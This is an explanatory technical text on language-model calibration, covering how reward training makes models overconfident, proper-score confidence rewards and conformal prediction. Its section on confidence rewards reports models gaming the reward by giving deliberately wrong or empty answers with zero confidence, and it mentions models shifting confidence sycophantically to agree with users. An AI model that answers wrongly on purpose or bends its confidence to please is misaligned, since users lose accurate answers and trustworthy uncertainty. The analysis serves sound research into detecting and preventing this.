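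The formula suggests why one temperature can work on several tests. With b = 0.1, reward training turns calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.917, 0.992 and 0.99996. Dividing the new logits by a temperature of 5.7 gives 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86, which removes most of the error but not all of it.

This works only if rewards follow the chances of being right. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, but people prefer B's tone, so the average rewards are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. With b = 0.1, the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.17. No temperature can bring it back to 0.6, because dividing a logit by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reward training might do damage that a temperature can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argued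 that the size of the shift after RLHF varies from case to case. They trained a correction that predicts a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model was almost perfectly calibrated on MMLU, and OpenAI says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The post-training included RLHF, but the report only plots calibration before and after post-training as a whole, so we can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other steps.

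Researchers outside the company have had to rely on models whose developers release both versions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The 2026 comparison on MMLU covers newer models, with and without the chat format, which marks the question as the user's turn and the answer as the assistant's. These are the ECEs:

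| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, fine-tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027, while accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. The chat format therefore explains only a small part of the damage. The smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time in the chat format, so its ECE of 0.42 is about what we'd expect if it were certain of every answer. (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes these errors as covering all four options, but the smaller Gemma's Brier score of 0.42 is too high for that and fits only the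 top answer.)

The increase in calibration error also varies a lot between model families. In the chat format, the larger Llama model's ECE is less than twice its base version's, while the smaller Gemma model's is almost seven times its base version's. All six models went through several stages of fine-tuning with different data, so we can't tell from the table which stage raised the error.

### One lineage, three stages

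Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to separating the training stages in their 2025 paper on semantic calibration by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. We'd expect this if the objective matters, since base and supervised training minimize cross-entropy on text and DPO doesn't. The supervised version's better calibration is also evidence that fine-tuning in general isn't the cause. But all three versions come from one model, and the DPO stage changed the data as well as the loss. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on the same preferred responses, one with cross-entropy and the other with DPO.

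Nakkiran and colleagues' larger collection of instruction-tuned models was mostly overconfident. The exception was on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. They were overconfident when they did the same on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't rule out calibration in reward-trained models.

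### Losing the ranking as well

A model can be overconfident and still give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 50% on average. Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence, such as temperature scaling for a yes-or-no forecast, doesn't change the AUROC.

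Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, they drew 12 answers and used the spread of their meanings as the measure of uncertainty. They drew the answers either from one phrasing of the question or from six paraphrases. They call the AUROC a measure of calibration, but it measures only the ranking:

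| Answers drawn from | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One phrasing | 87.5% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Six phrasings | 88.1% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

With one phrasing, the chat version's AUROC was 8 to 10 points lower than the base version's. Correcting the chat version's confidence afterwards with an increasing function couldn't recover this, because the confidence lacked the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking the question in six ways recovered about half of the gap for the chat version and barely changed the base version's AUROC.

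Cox and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model overfit to the exact wording of a question. Sharpening would also produce this pattern. If a model has two plausible answers and fine-tuning raises the leading one's probability from 0.6 to 0.99, then 12 samples from one phrasing will probably all agree. A paraphrase may put the other answer slightly ahead, and sharpening then raises that answer's probability close to 1. The uncertainty that used to make samples from a single phrasing disagree now shows up only as disagreement between phrasings.

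After fine-tuning on rewards, a model's probabilities often still rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, well enough to be useful. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, which Nakkiran and colleagues cite, chat models' probabilities "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions. Such a model can still decide which answers to send to a human, if someone first uses labelled examples to measure how often answers with a given probability are correct.

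### Confidence that the model states

Many users never see token probabilities and ask the model how sure it is. The stated number is just more text, and the formula for the optimum treats it differently from the answer. Suppose a response consists of an answer a and a stated confidence s, and the reward depends only on whether a is right. Then

q(a, s) is proportional to q₀(a) × q₀(s given a) × exp(r(a)/b)

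The exponential doesn't contain s, so the distribution of stated confidence after each answer is the same as before. A correctness reward doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence more or less honestly. The stated confidence can still change as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the number.

When a reward model replaces the checker, the stated confidence can affect the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding random confidence scores to two copies of existing responses, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. A reward model and a DPO-trained model both consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether people had chosen or rejected the response. When the better response had a low score and the worse response had a high one, both models picked the worse response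 much more often.

Training can amplify a small preference of this kind. If stating high confidence adds 0.5 to the reward and b = 0.1, the odds of stating it rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

Leng and colleagues also compared two supervised models with versions further trained with PPO or DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the supervised models gave a broad range of confidence scores, while the further-trained versions gave mostly high ones. In the researchers' own PPO runs on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy generally rose across six datasets, but stated confidence got worse on both ECE and AUROC.

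The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't fully explain those runs. Leng and colleagues' standard PPO training used prompts that didn't ask for a confidence score, so the responses rarely if ever included one. The training may instead have favoured assertive wording in general, which then carried over to the scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) provides some evidence for that. It scored expressions of certainty with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements scored 4.03, statements with a strengthening phrase 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. If b = 1, the difference of 5.9 between plain and hedged statements multiplies the odds of the plain one by about 360. Plain statements also beat strengthened ones, so this reward model penalized hedging more than it rewarded displays of certainty. Sampling at the maximum temperature didn't remove the models'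 bias toward strengthening phrases over hedges, so fixing token probabilities doesn't necessarily fix the wording.

### Is the stated number better than the token probability?

Studies disagree about whether a fine-tuned model's stated confidence or its probabilities are better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence combined with temperature scaling was generally better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often cutting the ECE by more than half. In the 2026 comparison, fine-tuned models in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for token probabilities. The base models' stated percentages were also poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39.

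The two studies measured different things. The 2026 comparison put each of the four options into the model's own turn and prompted it for its confidence in that option, so three of the four answers it rated were wrong. A model that gives 90% confidence every time has an ECE of 0.65 on this test, even if it would usually choose the right option. A temperature fitted to data also improved the earlier result, and the 2026 comparison didn't use one.

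In the 2026 test, models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user proposed it. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". So part of the overconfidence comes from where the answer appears, and moving it to the user's turn reduces the error without retraining.

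RLHF also makes models more likely to adjust their stated confidence to agree with the user, according to research on sycophancy cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### Models trained to reason

Developers now train reasoning models largely by checking their answers and rewarding the correct ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes these models as systematically overconfident and concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't make them calibrated. Systems that use stated confidence to decide which answers need checking therefore miss wrong answers stated with high confidence.

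Ma and colleagues tracked how calibration changed as they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, with eight responses per problem. To separate overconfidence from other errors, they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | about 0.88 | above 0.98 |
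| Variance of confidence | 0.006 | about 0.001 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |

The confidence here is probably a number the model stated rather than the product of all the token probabilities in a solution, which would be far smaller. Even if every token had a probability of 0.99, a 1,000-token solution would have a probability of only about 0.00004. If it is a stated number, the formula for the optimum doesn't explain the rise in confidence, which must be a side effect of the training.

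Most of the overconfidence was there before GRPO, which added only 0.05 to an error of 0.31. Qwen3-8B isn't a base model, since its developers had already fine-tuned it. Across five mathematics tests, its average ECE before GRPO was 0.435. The experiment therefore supports the claim that correctness rewards worsen overconfidence, but not the claim that they are its main cause.

The small variance is a separate problem. When nearly every response comes with a confidence close to 0.98, the confidence can do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that this narrow range also makes the problem harder to fix, because later training can reward a low confidence only when the model states one, which it rarely does.

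### When fine-tuned models look calibrated

Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.05 on average. Reward training usually raises accuracy, which can lower the ECE by itself. If a model's confidence is always 0.98 and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its ECE drops from 0.38 to 0.08, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the overconfident models in their collection, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this limit.

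This makes results on easier tests hard to interpret. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on medical licensing questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. This compares two generations of model rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, and part of GPT-4's advantage could come from knowing more medicine.

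Models that process both images and text are a clearer exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models before and after fine-tuning, on several datasets of questions about pictures. Fine-tuning worsened calibration on some datasets but improved it on more. These models learned from example answers, not rewards, so the result fits the distinction between those two kinds of training. They also started from a different point than an ordinary base model, because the early LLaVA versions had only just learned to connect images to text and may have had more room to improve.

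Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers can also counter myths that the base model learned from its training text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF.

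## Rewards that restore the incentive to be calibrated

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to state its confidence honestly. Developers can fix this by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and adding a proper score for q to the reward. The model then does best by stating its true chance of being right. With some proper scores, though, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

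### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that this answer is right.

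Suppose again that A is the right answer to 70% of a group of questions and B is the right answer to the other 30%. Answering A with a confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for A with a confidence of 1 and 0.09 for B with a confidence of 0.3. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0.

This reward calibrates the confidence the model writes, but not the probability with which it gives each answer. If the model answers A with probability v and B otherwise, and reports its confidence honestly each time, its average reward is 0.49v + 0.09(1 − v). This is highest at v = 1, so the model still does best by always answering A.

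*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, where a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a target of t. Multiplying all points by 1 − t keeps the penalty finite. If the model answers whenever q is above t, averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which are half the rewards above.

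### When a wrong answer earns more

Now replace the squared error with the log score. A right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best q is still p, but the expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At an even chance this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. A surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns ln 1 = 0, so the model does better by giving up. The table shows the average reward for an honest confidence under three rewards:

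| Chance of being right | Squared error | Squared error, doubled | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberate mistake gets a higher reward on average than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the squared error creates the same problem when that chance is below 50%.

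To see which scores are safe, let the reward for being right be λ and subtract any proper loss. If p rises slightly, the best q rises too, but near its best value a small change in q makes no first-order difference. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

λ − (loss if right − loss if wrong)

with both losses taken at q = p. For squared error, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no λ works for every p. At p = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 4.6.

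Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer −1, which was never right. With the log score, it soon answered −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE. With squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

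They didn't see this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find it on real questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

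| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With squared error, doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The unsafe rewards reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions, where the model gains most by giving up. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. On the original HotpotQA, where the model could get about 66% right, neither changed accuracy much. This fits the theory's thresholds, but it doesn't fully explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse, since they also trained on questions with missing paragraphs. Their model was larger, and they suspect that model size matters as well as the data.

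Giving the log score a smaller weight largely solves the problem. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the expected reward increases with p whenever p is above 1/203. Accuracy with this weight stayed close to accuracy with the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 to remove the incentive that remains when p is below 1/203.

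A reward can lower accuracy even when a model can't increase it by making deliberate mistakes. One such reward is a proper score that gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On the easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was 33% with this reward and 53% with the correctness reward.

That score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. At p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. With squared error, both lower it by 0.04. A model that always found the best q would behave the same way under either score. Trained models don't always find it, and Tan and colleagues found that the models' errors tended to be in the direction that the score penalized less.

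### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. They trained it either on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, or on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on five or six other datasets:

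| Training data and reward | Accuracy, similar | ECE, similar | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
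| Mathematics: with squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward greatly reduced the calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. With the correctness reward on HotpotQA, the ECE equaled the error rate in both kinds of test, as it would for a model that was certain of every answer.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new reward, because the model trained on correctness alone had never been trained to state a confidence. A fairer comparison is with a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training some forecast of correctness on a proper loss, whether or not the same model also writes the answer. However, running one model takes less compute than running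 two.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with squared error had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The gains varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the correctness reward and still 0.23 with squared error.

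The averages over other datasets also hide large errors in opposite directions. After training on HotpotQA with squared error, the model answered 91% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, so the model was mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA it answered only 12% correctly, and its ECE of 0.34 must be mostly overconfidence. The model had learned to state moderate confidence but did not adjust it enough for unfamiliar questions.

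### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to train only the model's confidence, not its answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model generate an answer, held it fixed, and rewarded only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the model couldn't raise its reward by changing its answer, the method could safely use the log score (clipped slightly, since the log of zero is infinite).

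On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, so the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations had a similar ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.82.

The ECE of the model trained on TriviaQA fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE hardly changed (0.282 to 0.293), though its AUROC improved.

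Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with squared error, starting from their correctness-trained model. When they applied the squared-error reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, because the model could get the maximum reward by giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, slightly worse than training both together.

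### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Developers can also repair the probabilities of the answers themselves by returning to cross-entropy after reward training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this calibration-aware fine-tuning. They took four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO and trained them to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE of the top answer on similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions:

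| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

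Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling for all four models on similar questions, and for two of them on ARC-Challenge. It also raised accuracy on similar questions by one to four points. When a judge model compared open-ended responses, it chose the fine-tuned version between 46% and 62% of the time, so fine-tuning didn't noticeably undo the earlier alignment.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Their explanation is that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. But a model that is right 83% of the time could give every top answer a probability of 0.83, which would calibrate its confidence without changing any answer. So for confidence calibration, such a threshold can exist only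 if the model can't represent this kind of correction, like the logistic regression that couldn't apply a nonlinear function to its own logit. Training on the miscalibration penalty alone led to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

A reward can do the same job as a proper loss on the answer probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one that samples an option a with probability p(a) and pays c(a) − p(a), where c(a) is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is

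Σ p(a) × (c(a) − p(a)) × ∇ ln p(a) = Σ (c(a) − p(a)) ∇p(a)

where ∇ is the gradient in the model's parameters. This is half the gradient that lowers the squared error Σ (c(a) − p(a))². When A is right 70% of the time and has a probability of 0.7, the average payment for each option is zero and the update stops, whereas a plain correctness reward would keep pushing A towards 1. If the right option is known, as in Xiao and colleagues' data, training directly on a proper loss reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

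### Confidence stuck on a few values

Even when honest confidence earns the highest reward, training can fail to produce it if the model rarely writes low values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5 before training. Training with a calibration reward lowered the ECE, but the confidence stayed on a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

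A reward of correctness minus squared error gives a model an incentive to vary its stated confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 30% of the other half. Always stating 0.6 gives a perfect ECE and an average reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Stating 0.9 on the first half and 0.3 on the second raises the average reward to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. But if the model states 0.3 in only 1% of its responses, a group of eight responses will include it only about 8% of the time, so training can rarely reinforce it.

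This clustering isn't inevitable. On HotpotQA, the confidence values from Damani and colleagues' model covered the full range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from a base model may have helped, although the base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated.

Ma and colleagues argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and they train the two with separate rewards. They report accuracy on par with ordinary GRPO and better calibration. The p² result shows that the two goals agree at the optimum, but they could still conflict earlier in training. The separate confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues object that this isn't a proper score, which could matter when a model can't tell which questions it will get right. If such a model always answers 70% of the questions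 correctly and always fails on the rest, a confidence of 1 minimizes the average absolute difference from each question's own accuracy, even though the calibrated confidence is 0.7. Smoothing over more questions would reduce this bias.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the squared-error reward with rewards for diversity and for performance at chosen levels of risk. Removing the squared-error reward had little effect or helped, so scoring each answer separately may not be the only useful training signal.

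### Simple corrections to a stated confidence

The equivalence between calibration and simple corrections applies to a stated confidence q, treated as a forecast of whether the answer is right. Correcting only q doesn't change the correctness part of the reward, so the reward rises by as much as the squared error falls. The earlier bounds therefore hold, with the post-processing gap being the possible gain in reward on new questions from correcting q.

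This correction should also be easier to learn than the one for the meanings of answers, because the model doesn't have to predict its answer in advance. It has already written its reasoning and answer when it states its confidence, so it only needs to change a number.

Training doesn't always make even this correction. In the experiments of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still had an ECE of 0.148 after training, although its AUROC was 0.91. Replacing each stated confidence with the observed frequency of right answers at that confidence would lower the model's mean squared error by at least 0.148², or about 0.022. The scale of eleven values can't be the main cause, because rounding to the nearest tenth changes a confidence by at most 0.05.

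Overfitting can also leave the model miscalibrated on new questions, since the reward matches its confidence to its accuracy on the training questions. Damani and colleagues went through their training questions only once, which makes this less likely.

Miscalibration on unfamiliar questions is harder to fix by correcting q alone. A confidence of 0.5 from the HotpotQA-trained model is probably too low on CommonsenseQA and too high on SimpleQA. No single function of q can correct both errors, so the model would have to identify the kind of question and match its confidence to its accuracy on that kind.

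## Conformal prediction as a guarantee that does not depend on training

No training method or correction described so far can guarantee that a network's probabilities will match the observed frequencies on new cases. Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, which holds for any network. It returns a set of candidate answers instead of one answer with a probability. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the coverage, which is how often the set contains the true answer, is then at least 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

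### Scores, a threshold and a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and n labelled examples that played no part in its training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the network's probability for that answer.
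2. Compute the score of the true answer for each held-out example.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.75, the set for a new photograph contains every class with a probability of at least 0.25. For example, the set is {cat} when the network gives 0.97 to cat, 0.02 to dog and 0.01 to fox, and {cat, dog} when it gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

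A set can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.35, an answer would need a probability of at least 0.65 to be included, and no class in the second photograph has a probability that high. With fewer than nine held-out examples, the position in step 3 would lie beyond the end of the list, so the only safe choice is to return every answer.

If no scores tie, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.1 and 99 examples, the coverage is between 90% and 91%.

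### Proof from exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable, and so are cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck, even though each draw changes the odds for the next.

We fix the network and the score before looking at any of the 100 cases and apply the same score to all of them, so the 100 scores are exchangeable too. As *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the new case has no special status among the 100. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

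The new score is at or below the 90th smallest held-out score exactly when its rank is 90 or less. This has a probability of 90/100, and it is also exactly when the set contains the true answer. For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, which gives the upper bound. With 100 examples, for instance, the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. Ties can only raise it.

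The proof uses no property of the network, so the guarantee holds even if the network memorized its training set or was trained on smoothed labels. But the held-out examples must not have been used to train it. An overfitted network gives its training labels probabilities close to 1, so a threshold computed from training examples would be too low and the prediction sets would be too small.

The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. Once we fix the threshold using one set of 99 examples, its coverage on all future cases typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 examples, the typical difference is about 1 point. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates this effect of size by comparing held-out sets of 100 and 1,000 examples.

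### How coverage differs from calibration

The two promises are easy to confuse because they share terminology. Researchers usually call the held-out examples a "calibration set", and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) calls a set predictor "well-calibrated" if the fraction of its sets that contain the true answer matches its stated confidence level.

Coverage is a single average over all cases. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and their sets always contain the true answer, while the other 20% are hard and their sets contain it only half the time. The coverage is then

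0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but someone with a hard case would be wrong to assume that the set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. A calibrated network might give its answers a probability of 0.99 on easy cases and 0.5 on hard ones, so the user would know which answers to check.

If the coverage is exactly 90%, then always forecasting a 0.9 probability that the set contains the true answer is perfectly calibrated. But like a constant forecast of the base rate of rain, this forecast doesn't distinguish one case from another. The sets can carry more information, since a larger set often means a harder case.

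### Coverage for each case

Ideally, the set would have 90% coverage for every description x. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25.

Conditional coverage would prevent this, because it requires the chosen level of coverage at almost every x. But Barber and colleagues recall earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee it for every possible distribution. If no description ever occurs twice, the held-out data might contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and without further assumptions, similar patients might respond quite differently. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, a method that guarantees conditional coverage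 must then return ranges of infinite average length at almost every x.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to run conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage, so that the sets miss at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all of these misses fall in one group with 10% of the patients, the sets miss only 5% of that group. The sets would usually be much wider than at 95%, but the paper proves that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution when no two patients have the same description.

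We can manage the problem by choosing a limited number of groups in advance. In the example with easy and hard cases, we could compute a separate threshold for each kind if we can recognize a hard case from its description. Each group needs its own held-out examples. If only 20 held-out examples are hard, the threshold for hard cases is the 19th smallest of their scores, and their coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Hard cases will usually get larger prediction sets than with a single threshold.

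Researchers are still looking for compromises between these two kinds of coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews many of them. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) points out that when methods that try to adapt to each input have few held-out examples, their average set size can change a lot from one held-out sample to the next.

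### Calibration for every distribution

A similar limit applies to calibration. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which are fitted on held-out data, can't provide a calibration guarantee that holds for every network and every distribution. The guarantee they consider is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a forecast is within ε of the event's true frequency at that forecast, where ε shrinks to zero as the held-out set grows.

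To see why, compare two situations. In one, every case is a fair coin flip. In the other, a random half of the events are certain to happen and the rest are certain not to. If the network never gives the same output twice, we see at most one label for each output, so the held-out data look the same in both situations.

Now suppose that a method returns an interval for the event's frequency at each output, and that in every situation the interval contains the true frequency with probability at least 1 − α. When outcomes are certain, the frequency is 0 or 1 and equals the label, so the interval must usually contain the label. Because the data look the same, this must also hold for the coin flips, where the interval also has to contain 0.5. It contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α, and it is then at least 0.5 wide. Its average width is therefore at least

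0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α

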